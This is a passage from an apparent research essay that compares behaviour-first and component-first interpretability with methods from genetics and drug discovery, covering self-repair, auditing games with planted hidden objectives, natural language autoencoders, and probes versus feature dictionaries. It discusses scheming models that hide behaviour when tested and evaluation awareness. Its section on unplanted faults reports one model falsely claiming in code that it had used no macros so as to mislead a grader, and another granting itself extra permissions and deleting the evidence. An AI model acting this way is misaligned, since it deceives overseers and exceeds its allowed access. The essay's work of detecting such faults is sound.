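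Much of the repair may have little to do with backup parts. Near the end of the computation, the model divides its activations by a number that reflects their overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head often makes the activations smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If *S* is the number before ablation and *S*′ the number after it, and nothing else responds, the score changes by

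(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what earlier components write and have less to cancel when the head is missing.

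Interpretability researchers, like zebrafish researchers, can also get different answers about the same part from different ways of disabling it. Rushing and Nanda studied one head, chosen as a clear example, on the 2% of words where its direct effect was largest and where they expected normalisation to amplify the remaining activations most. Normalisation amplified them on about 91% of those words when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of those words when they replaced it with zero.

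Self-repair resembles genetic compensation only loosely in other respects. A fish cell responds to the destruction of faulty RNA by changing the activity of other genes, whereas a network's weights don't change and later components compute with different inputs. This makes self-repair easier to study, because researchers can hold every later component at its original output and measure what the head contributes without compensation from them, as Rushing and Nanda did to isolate the effect of normalisation.

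Researchers are also disabling heads in groups. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how language models recover from corrupted input. It tests whether the recovery depends on particular heads by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer give equal weight to every earlier word, so they can no longer select the relevant ones. Disabling several heads together can expose a backup that would hide the effect of disabling only one, but it is also more likely to cause general damage.

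Self-repair is a greater danger to component-first surveys, which may ablate thousands of parts one at a time and set aside those that seem to do nothing. Behaviour-first researchers usually begin with evidence that a part is involved, so they will find it odd if ablating the part has no effect, and will be inclined to test it again. They can still draw the wrong conclusion, but they are less likely to overlook the part.

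### What geneticists now require, and what interpretability has adopted

Geneticists responded to these failures by requiring stronger evidence. They expect an association to appear again in a separate group of people and to pass the strict threshold used in genome-wide studies. Border and colleagues also registered their analyses in advance, so they could not look at the data and then choose whichever definition of depression gave the best result.

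Stainier and colleagues recommend comparing a morpholino knockdown with a mutant. If the two differ, researchers should inject the morpholino into fish that already lack the working gene, as Rossi's team did. Any additional defect must have a cause other than the loss of that gene. *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* (Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues, 2020) describes another test, in which researchers alter the short stretch of DNA that corresponds to the morpholino's binding site but leave the gene working. If the morpholino still causes the defect, the target gene is not responsible.

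Stainier and colleagues also ask for more than one method of disabling the gene, a range of doses and, where possible, observers who don't know which embryos were treated. They want researchers to attempt a rescue, then repeat it with RNA for a broken version of the gene, which should not work. Earlier guidelines already included rescue experiments, but careful researchers who followed them still got knockdown results that mutants did not reproduce. Rossi's team found that RNA for Emilin repaired embryos missing a different protein, Egfl7, so a successful rescue shows that the added part can do the job, but not that it normally does.

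Interpretability researchers already use something like rescue. They copy activations from a normal run into a damaged run and check whether the behaviour returns. Tigges and colleagues restored a neuron's activations from a written description. These tests have the same limit. Joad and colleagues could make models refuse by steering along any of 11 different directions, so success with one direction does not show that the model normally uses it.

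Replication is becoming more common. Vetter and colleagues found features like the "toxic persona" in other models, and inneratom-ai repeated the pruning of neurons in 23 models. Statistical standards have developed more slowly. *Dead Salmons* describes the tests that Shi and colleagues (2024) designed for circuits as the closest existing version of those it recommends. It says that researchers have introduced random baselines and similar remedies case by case. It also says that one common measure of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm is typically reported as a single number, with no estimate of uncertainty.

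The paper exempts exploratory work from these rules, but argues that a practical success needs them as much as a theoretical claim does. This matters for anyone who works from proxy tasks. Suppose a team tries 20 steering vectors, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by accident. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team could estimate the risk in its own experiment by trying 20 random directions at the same strength and recording the best result. It could then test its chosen vector on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

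## Finding behaviour that a model does not show

Researchers who start from behaviour first need a behaviour to explain. A scheming model has a reason to act well whenever it suspects a test, so its developers might never see the behaviour they should be investigating. Researchers who start from components think their approach matters most in such cases, because a full account of a model's parts would include any that become active only after release.

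### Whether looking inside can rule out deception

In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda sets out an argument he used to believe for looking inside models. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its internal processing would be much harder. In its strongest version, the argument is that interpretability is the only reliable way to tell whether such a model is safe. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* imagined a model that encrypts its harmful thoughts and passes every test until it is too late. But a model capable of this might also be able to make its activations unreadable.

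Nanda now thinks the argument holds the two kinds of method to different standards. It is right about the flaws of judging a model by its outputs, but assumes that looking inside has no equally serious flaws. Researchers might well find evidence of deception in a model's internals, but to rule deception out, they would have to know they had missed nothing. It is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or even 99.99% of the model would be enough. A commenter on Gao's post made much the same point about hidden structure.

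To get around this, one reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations cover small pieces of a model and account for more like 20–50% of those pieces. Something could also be hidden in the part that researchers think they understand, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that the labels on its features don't describe.

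The reply about missing structure is convincing, but only against the claim that interpretability can rule out a hidden fault. Finding a fault takes much less understanding than ruling one out. Nanda himself wants interpretability used alongside other imperfect safeguards, partly because it is likely to fail in different cases from them.

### A fly eye on the edge of failure

Geneticists often study genes whose role is invisible in a healthy organism. Hartwell's yeast mutants looked normal until he warmed them, and many yeast deletions seemed harmless until researchers changed the growing conditions. In a sensitised screen, geneticists weaken one process so that a second, smaller fault in the same process becomes visible.

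In *Ras1 and a Putative Guanine Nucleotide Exchange Factor Perform Crucial Steps* (1991), Simon, Bowtell and colleagues used this method to look for the proteins that pass on a signal inside a cell in the fly's eye. The eye has about 800 units, each with eight light-sensing cells. One of the eight, called R7, develops only if a protein named Sevenless receives this signal from outside the cell. Without Sevenless, the cell that should become R7 helps to make the lens instead.

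The simplest approach was to look for mutants with no R7. Other researchers had found two genes this way. One appeared to make the signal, and the other makes a protein in the cell's nucleus that was unlikely to be involved in the early steps. Simon and colleagues suspected that the undiscovered genes were also used in other signalling systems that the fly needs. A fly with two damaged copies of such a gene would die, or its eyes would be too disorganised to tell whether R7 was there. A fly with one damaged copy would make about half the usual amount of the protein, which is normally enough, so its eyes would look healthy.

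They therefore created flies in which half the usual supply of a signalling protein was not enough. They altered the *sevenless* gene so that its protein worked less well at higher temperatures. Flies with the altered gene had R7 cells at 22.7°C but not at 24.3°C, so at the lower temperature the signal was only just strong enough. The team then gave male flies a mutagen, bred offspring that carried the altered gene, and kept them at 22.7°C. If a new mutation halved the supply of a protein that passes the signal on, the offspring should lack R7 cells.

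They checked about 30,000 offspring with an optical method that works on live flies. About 2% of females and under 1% of males lacked R7 even without a new mutation, which would have produced hundreds of false positives. They bred from the flies that lacked R7 to see which defects were heritable, and found 20 mutations in seven genes. In flies with one of these mutations, usually fewer than 10% of the eye's units were normal, compared with more than 90% in flies without one. None of the 20 mutations stopped R7 from developing when a fly had only a single copy of the mutation and a normal *sevenless* gene.

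The team identified two of the seven genes. One makes Ras1, which belongs to a family of proteins that relay signals inside cells. The other, *Son of sevenless*, makes a protein that resembles an activator of Ras in yeast. Sevenless therefore seemed to work by switching on Ras. Four of the seven genes were also needed for the other light-sensing cells, as the team would expect if different signalling systems share parts. According to course notes from the University of Washington (2004), this work and studies of worms were the first to show that Ras signalling has a role in normal development.

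Researchers could look for hidden faults in a model in a similar way, without a complete account of its parts. They would weaken whatever normally holds a behaviour back and see what appears, much as Anthropic did when it subtracted evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda suggests versions of this that don't require access to activations. For example, researchers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it is not being tested, or ask many copies of the model the same questions and look for inconsistent answers.

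But Simon and colleagues already knew about Sevenless and R7. Their screen revealed hidden causes of a known trait, and it would have missed genes that affect a trait nobody was checking. A weakened system also fails more easily for irrelevant reasons. The fly geneticists could breed from a suspect fly to find out whether it carried a mutation, while researchers who weaken a model have to show that the misbehaviour was already in the model and not created by the weakening.

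### Four teams and a hidden motive

Researchers can test their methods on a fault they have hidden themselves. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a secret objective and other groups try to discover it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran with four teams.

The hidden objective involved reward models, which developers use in training to score a chatbot's answers as a person might. Marks and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim to please reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

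Three of the four teams had access to a sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the odd behaviours. They asked the teams to identify its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The teams chatted with the model and listed its quirks. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also started its answers with the first words of a supposed private note, and in continuing the note it sometimes revealed that it was taking care not to mention reward models. Some teams searched its activations with sparse autoencoders.

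All three teams with training data found the right answer, and the team without it failed. In the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents about reward models in 90 minutes. The team had given the model a sentence describing an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded to text about reward models' errors, which led the team to the documents.

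Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data, using the same sentence, was just as good at finding the documents, so the result was less of a success for a catalogue of features than it looked at first. The autoencoder did have an advantage when the starting point was a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the data for similar text found only other recipes, whereas features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe. The researchers turned these features on and off and showed that the features caused the model to add chocolate.

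The game is less relevant to hidden behaviour than it seems, because only the model's motive was hidden. The chocolate it put in its recipes was visible to anyone. The teams were like a geneticist who has a mutant fly and needs to find the gene responsible. Their success is weak evidence of how well they would do with a model that behaves perfectly until its release.

A larger set of games gives less support for looking inside a model. *AuditBench* (2026) introduces 56 language models with planted behaviours, and an AI agent that investigates them with different sets of tools. Tools that read a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only send prompts and read the answers, especially when other AI models wrote a wide variety of prompts. The agent found planted behaviours more easily when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations.

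### Turning activations into text

Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) might let an auditor find a hidden motive without the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation, producing *ĥ*. They train the two together to reduce the average squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², and report the result as

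score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the text does not help the reconstructor, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The verbaliser scores well only if its text contains the information the reconstructor needs.

The formula does not require the text to be readable or true, so the team first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written. This gave a score of about 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as their scores improved. To check whether the explanations carried information in a hidden code, the team paraphrased them or translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

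The explanations can also reveal information that the model uses but does not mention. The team asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations and steered Claude with the difference. This made Claude give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The researchers warn that Claude's behaviour on this prompt is brittle and that they could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service.

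In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent investigated a version of the model from Marks and colleagues' game without access to the model's training data. The agent discovered the hidden motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

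The agent also had help that a real auditor might lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer where earlier researchers had already found a feature for reward-model errors. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but never reward models. The NLA helped the agent explain the quirks but did not significantly increase the number it found.

A success rate of 12–15% is useful for finding a fault but almost worthless for excluding one. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and their audit would detect one 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to

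(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) ≈ 8.6%

With an audit that detected 99% of hidden objectives, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. Repeating the weaker audit many times would help little if every attempt missed the same kinds of objective.

### What Claude recognised but did not write

The team also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 had not put into words. They generated explanations at 50 random positions in the responses in each transcript. If another model classified any of the 50 explanations as referring to a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing evaluation awareness.

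Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while programming, and reports signs in 16% of cases that Claude suspected a test, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on.

Because nobody can check these figures against what Claude "really" believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed in the expected direction. The figures rose when the team steered Claude toward evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When the team made the prompts of 11 tests more realistic, the figures fell or stayed the same, though some differences were small enough to be noise. This is fairly strong evidence that the explanations track something related to evaluation awareness.

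It is much weaker evidence about how often Claude suspects a test. Even if each explanation had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than Claude had openly expressed, apparently because 50 positions covered little of each long response. The team recommends using the figures to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

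### Explanations that are partly invented

Anthropic says the most important limitation of NLAs is that their explanations can be wrong. For example, an explanation of a poem about a carrot quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Anyone can catch this mistake by reading the poem, but an invented claim about what the model was thinking is much harder to catch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for nearby words. They look for repeated themes and try to confirm them by other methods. But these rules of thumb come from claims about the text and may not work as well for claims about the model's reasoning.

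A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an explanation describes an activation either, because an explanation can identify an activation without describing it, much as a phone number identifies a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which a similar system's explanations were good enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

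Training an NLA for longer does not necessarily make it more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Scores on every test of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing when a book was written and which mathematical technique the model had used, even though reconstruction kept improving. They may have been replacing information that matters to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor.

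Bazzani and Mossing made the explanations substantially more accurate by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward also covers only claims that someone can check, so it does not directly protect against false claims about the model's reasoning.

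### Faults that nobody planted

Anthropic has also used NLAs on faults that arose by accident. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian long before Claude began its reply, as if it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their answers had not, and they found such cases.

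In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros (small stored programs) after the user told it not to, and added a line to its code saying it had used none. The explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of the same model found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

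In these three cases the odd behaviour was already visible, and the NLA suggested a reason for it. Bazzani and Mossing describe one audit that comes closer to finding a hidden fault. While Claude Opus 4.8 was in training, researchers noticed in NLA explanations that the model sometimes seemed to be thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned grading.

It is less clear how much NLAs add when nobody has planted the fault. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours from ordinary use of several models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that produces random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them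 "a" and "b".

They then showed an AI agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with NLAs, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that answers questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The NLA's explanations stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

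Karvonen and colleagues think planted faults are easier because narrow training leaves an idea in the activations that is unrelated to the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, where the agent can already see it. They also reconsidered four of the case studies from the original work on NLAs, including the replies in Russian, and found that an AI model could guess the cause in each from a description of the behaviour. Three of the four researchers had helped develop NLAs, which makes this criticism more credible.

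Their test, as they acknowledge, covers only behaviours whose causes anyone can find by changing the prompt. Developers most need to look inside a model when no such experiment is available. The result is a reason to doubt the tools in those harder cases, but it doesn't show that the tools fail there.

### Whether auditing games favour either strategy

An NLA does not exactly fit either strategy, because researchers can apply it without naming a behaviour in advance and it produces no list of parts. It also can't show how a model computes anything. Researchers still have to choose where to apply it, since each explanation runs to about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Strange behaviour is the most obvious guide to where to look, so researchers often end up using NLAs in behaviour-first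 investigations.

The games give some evidence against relying on a catalogue of features made from general text, since the catalogue lacked the one idea that mattered. No team had a complete account of a model's parts, so the games don't show how useful one would be. They are also biased towards behaviour-first methods, because the designers gave each model a behaviour to find.

A better test of the component-first argument would use models that behave normally on every prompt the auditors can try. Some would have a fault that appears only in conditions the auditors cannot reproduce, and others would have no fault, so the auditors would have to identify the sound models as well as the faulty ones.

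## Direct comparisons of the two strategies

An auditing game can show that a tool finds planted faults, but the game's designers choose which faults to plant. A fairer comparison would give both strategies the same task and measure success in the same way. Drug developers have argued about such a comparison since 2011, because they can start either from an effect on a disease or from a molecule in the body. Interpretability researchers now have a few direct comparisons too.

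### Two ways to look for a drug

In phenotypic screening, a drug company tests thousands of compounds on diseased cells or animals and keeps the ones that help, even if nobody knows how they work. In target-based discovery, the company first picks a molecule in the body, usually a protein, and looks for compounds that act on it. This approach became practical in the mid-1980s, when researchers could clone genes routinely, and many companies quickly switched to it.

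Target-based discovery is only roughly like starting from components, because the company picks a protein that it already connects with a disease. In 1960, for example, researchers found an abnormal chromosome in the white blood cells of people with a form of leukaemia. By 1985 others had linked it to a fused protein that seemed to drive the cancer, and chemists later developed the drug imatinib to block that protein. Imatinib counts as a target-based drug, but a geneticist would recognise the first 25 years of this work as a search from trait to gene.

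### Opposite answers from overlapping lists

In 2011 Swinney and Anthony examined the 259 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved from 1999 to 2008. Fifty were first-in-class small molecules, which worked in a way no earlier drug had. Swinney and Anthony credited phenotypic screening with 28 of these and target-based discovery with 17, even though the industry had concentrated on targets. Among follower drugs, which work in the same way as an existing drug, they credited target-based discovery with 83 and phenotypic screening with 30.

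The result helped to revive phenotypic screening, according to *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* (Vincent, Nueda and colleagues, 2022). But in 2014 Eder, Sedrani and Wiesmann of Novartis counted the first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 and credited target-based discovery with 78 of 113. The totals depend heavily on the counting rules, as the table shows. Its second row gives Swinney and Anthony's figures recalculated under one of Eder's rules.

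| What the count includes | Years | From a target | From an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinney and Anthony: small molecules | 1999–2008 | 17 | 28 |
| The same, with biologics added as target-based | 1999–2008 | 42 | 28 |
| Eder and colleagues: small molecules | 1999–2013 | 45 | 32 |
| Eder and colleagues: all drugs | 1999–2013 | 78 | 33 |
| The same, with a strict definition of phenotypic screening | 1999–2013 | 78 | 8 |

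Biologics are drugs such as antibodies and other proteins. Swinney and Anthony put them in a separate category, but Eder and colleagues counted them as target-based because their developers generally choose the target first. Counting biologics this way is enough to reverse the earlier result.

Eder and colleagues also reserved the term "phenotypic screening" for projects that tested many compounds without a target in mind, and only eight drugs qualified. Another 25 came from researchers who started with a promising compound. Swinney and Anthony had listed two of these, varenicline and nitisinone, under phenotypic screening. Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, derives from a plant substance known since 1912 to act like nicotine. Nitisinone, a treatment for a rare metabolic disease, comes from a family of weedkillers.

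Some drugs are hard to classify as either target-based or phenotypic. The developers of ezetimibe, a cholesterol-lowering drug, began with a target and then noticed that their compound had an effect in animals that the target did not explain. Researchers found ivacaftor by testing compounds on cells that carried versions of the cystic fibrosis gene. They had chosen the gene, but not how a drug should act on its protein. Vincent and colleagues call ivacaftor a phenotypic success, while Eder and colleagues leave it out of their eight phenotypic drugs.

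### Old projects and new methods

The extra five years also matter because drugs take so long to develop. Eder and colleagues found that a first-in-class drug typically took 22 years to go from the first publication of the underlying idea, target or compound to approval. The tools for target-based discovery matured between about 1985 and 2000, so many of the resulting drugs could not have been approved by 2008. All but four of the 33 drugs that started from an effect originated before 1985, when companies had little choice of method.

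Swinney and Anthony had considered this explanation. They looked for a delay in the running totals over the ten years they studied and saw no strong sign of one, according to pages of their paper reproduced in the course slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?* But ten years is a short period for projects that take more than twenty.

Target-based drugs also reached approval faster, in a median of 20 years instead of 25. This comparison is biased in their favour because a target-based project that began in 1990 was counted only if it finished within 23 years, whereas a slow project from the 1960s had about half a century.

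Later counts have not settled the matter. Ardigen's *Recent Successes in Phenotypic Drug Discovery and the Future of ML/AI Methods*, a vendor's blog post, covers new therapies from 1999 to 2017 and puts phenotypic screening ahead of target-based discovery, which has 44 approvals. It lists 29 antibodies separately, and counting those as target-based would raise the target-based total to 73. Even the figure of 44 is hard to reconcile with the 45 target-based small molecules that Eder and colleagues had already found by 2013.

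*Is Target-Based Drug Discovery Efficient?* (Sadri, 2023) reviewed about 32,000 articles and patents going back 150 years and concluded that the target-based approach appeared inefficient. Nobody could have used that approach for most of those years, so the older drugs are poor evidence about which method works better now.

### The projects that failed

All these counts start from successes. To compare the two methods, a company would need to know how many projects of each kind people had begun:

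success rate = approved drugs / projects begun

Suppose Swinney and Anthony's 28 phenotypic drugs came from 2,000 projects and their 17 target-based drugs from 1,000. Target-based discovery would have the higher success rate, 1.7% against 1.4%. If the numbers of projects were reversed, phenotypic screening would have the higher rate, 2.8% against 0.85%. Swinney and Anthony think the second case is more likely, because the industry was focused on targets during the years they studied. But Eder's dates suggest that many of the successful projects began earlier, when most work was phenotypic.

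The failures are only occasionally visible. Companies and universities have run many reporter gene assays, in which cells give off a signal when a particular gene becomes active, but Eder and colleagues found no first-in-class drug that came from one. Vincent and colleagues point out that doctors discovered new uses for drugs such as sildenafil by noticing unexpected effects in patients, whereas planned screens of existing drugs have led to no approved new uses. Lucky observations improve the record of starting from an effect, but a company can't plan them. The same may be true of exploratory interpretability work, such as the question that led Anthropic to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5.

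### Where each approach did well

The balance between the two strategies also differed widely by disease. Among Swinney and Anthony's small molecules, phenotypic screening led by seven to one for disorders of the central nervous system and by seven to three for infections, while target-based discovery led by five to three for cancer. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because cancer researchers can often identify a faulty protein, as they did with leukaemia, whereas the causes of most psychiatric illness are many and poorly understood.

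Vincent and colleagues suggest that diseases with many genetic causes may respond better to drugs that act on several targets at once. Phenotypic screening can find such a drug without anyone working out the right combination of targets. This complicates the argument that traits with many causes favour starting from the parts, because a search that starts from the trait may find a way to change it even while explaining little about it. Similarly, a steering vector might control a behaviour that thousands of components produce.

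Screens for an effect have also revealed targets that nobody would have chosen. Researchers who tested compounds against the hepatitis C virus found that some acted on a viral protein called NS5A, which has no known enzymatic activity. Drugs against NS5A are now a key part of combinations that clear the virus in more than 90% of patients. Gao hopes that component-first research will produce surprises like this, but this one came from screening for an effect.

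When researchers find a drug by its effects, they often don't know how it works. The mechanism was unclear or unknown for nine of the 33 such drugs in Eder's list. Researchers identified the molecular target of lenalidomide, a highly successful cancer drug, only several years after its approval. Even knowing the target doesn't always explain how a drug works. Daclatasvir works with fewer than one molecule for every 1,000 molecules of its target, NS5A, and identifying NS5A did not explain how so little of the drug could be enough.

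### Probes against feature dictionaries

Interpretability researchers can avoid the problem of unreported failures by running every method on the same tasks and publishing all the scores. Google DeepMind's team did this in early 2025, when it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation, so it can rely on superficial properties of its training examples. The team hoped that a probe limited to a few sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, because each feature should stand for a meaningful concept. The ordinary probes generalised better and needed less compute. Adapting the autoencoders to chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. This result was one of the reasons the team changed course.

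Anthropic had reported a milder conclusion in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, after testing classifiers for text about biological weapons. Classifiers that used features had advantages in a few situations but were considerably more complicated. Classifiers that used raw activations were a strong baseline, and Anthropic thought they might be preferable where performance mattered most.

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests both concept detection and steering. For detection, the simple averaging method behind persona vectors was among the best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, points out that prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering.

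The steering result mainly supports Nanda and colleagues' advice to try the simplest method first. It does not favour behaviour-first interpretability, because vectors made from contrasting examples also performed worse than prompts, and writing a prompt doesn't require looking inside the model. Prompts have limits too. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a test was real would have been of little use if the model did not treat that statement as true.

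Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of an existing feature dictionary, so every concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. This makes it harder to argue that the dictionary lost only because it lacked the right features. But a feature that responds to a concept may do little to produce it, just as a gene's activity in yeast was a poor guide to whether the yeast needed that gene. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, instead chose features by their effect on the model's output. This made steering with sparse autoencoders competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Some of the earlier failure at steering therefore came from how researchers picked features.

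### Neurons that need no training

A catalogue of components can consist of a model's own neurons instead of sparse autoencoder features, which require a second network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used open-weight models to test whether neurons are useful for safety work. They did the study in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Each neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running total. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat this vector as a ready-made steering vector that the model turns up or down according to context. In a companion study, they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which is useful in a steering vector. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of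 them, and a readout of what they add to the output.

The results depended on the opponent:

- For detecting harmful text, neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for similar text. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
- For steering, they did about as well as trained methods.
- For auditing, they helped to find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models.

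A trained classifier should have its largest advantage in detection, because its training examples show it the distinction it has to make, whereas a neuron does whatever it learned to do when the model was trained to predict text. It is more surprising that the neurons performed comparably at steering. This fits the finding of Arad and colleagues, because Shone and Dunlap also considered what a neuron contributes to the output.

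Shone and Dunlap's comparison would be more informative if it showed how well the classifier performs with different numbers of labelled examples. If the classifier needs only ten examples to outperform the neurons, almost any developer should train one. If it needs 10,000, the neurons would be valuable for new kinds of harm, for which few examples exist.

### Whether the contests are fair

A supporter of the component-first strategy could object that in most of these tests, researchers choose the target concept in advance, such as harmful intent or biological weapons, and collect labelled examples of it. A probe can then specialise in that concept, whereas a feature dictionary has to cover thousands of concepts, and its makers did not know which one the test would use.

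This is a good reason not to treat the scores as settling which strategy is better, but it is a weak argument for using a feature dictionary to monitor prompts. Developers often know what they want to detect, and if a probe catches more harmful requests, they should use the probe. Orgad and colleagues want interpretability researchers to compare their methods with standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, check that the results hold across settings, and show that an intervention does not damage other abilities. Researchers may still have learned something from a method that fails these tests, but that is not a reason to deploy it.

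Cost is part of fairness too. A catalogue is expensive to build and cheap to use again, like the yeast deletion collection. Suppose it costs *C* to build and *c* for each question, while a behaviour-first method costs *b* for each question. The catalogue becomes cheaper after *n* questions, where

*n* = *C* / (*b* − *c*)

If building a dictionary of components takes 10,000 hours of computing, and each question then takes 1 hour instead of the 11 needed when starting from behaviour, the dictionary saves time overall after 1,000 questions. A benchmark that ignores the time spent building the dictionary favours the component-first side, while one that counts all of that time against a single task favours the behaviour-first side. The calculation also assumes that both methods give equally good answers, which was not the case in the tests of harmful intent. The calculation is considerably different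 for neurons, because the model already has them and researchers only need to describe them.

### Scoring tools on what they discover

If it is unfair to judge a catalogue on already named concepts, researchers should judge it on whether it helps them find things that nobody has named. The yeast deletion collection met this standard when researchers used it to find new genes for growth on galactose.

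Shone and Dunlap's audits are a step in this direction. They compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to look for what the model had learned from fine-tuning. The models had backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger), emergent misalignment, or traits learned from data that seems unrelated to them (subliminal learning). Some of their methods find the behaviour from the weights, so an auditor does not have to wait for it to appear or stumble on its trigger.

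Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A low score on a test of that knowledge would suggest that the training had worked. They found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped them show how. A developer who checked only the test scores could therefore have released a model that still contained the dangerous information. This is one of the better arguments for looking at components, although Shone and Dunlap knew which knowledge to look for.

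The audits also benefited from an unmodified copy of the model and a short course of fine-tuning, so most of the differences between the two versions should relate to the planted behaviour. This advantage may not carry over to ordinary development. A commercial model goes through many kinds of training, and comparing its neurons before and after training would produce a long list of changes, most of them harmless.

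Tools that need no labelled examples are not always the best for discovery. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders helped an agent find one planted motive, but across AuditBench's 56 models the agent did best with tools that use only prompts.

A discovery contest would also need to count failed leads, because researchers publish the surprising features that turned out to matter and rarely list the ones that led nowhere. Both sides should receive the same model, the same number of hours and no hint about what might be wrong. They should submit every suspected fault in order of confidence, and independent testers should try to confirm each one. The score would include how many real faults and how many false leads each side submitted.

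## Whether findings carry over to other organisms and other models

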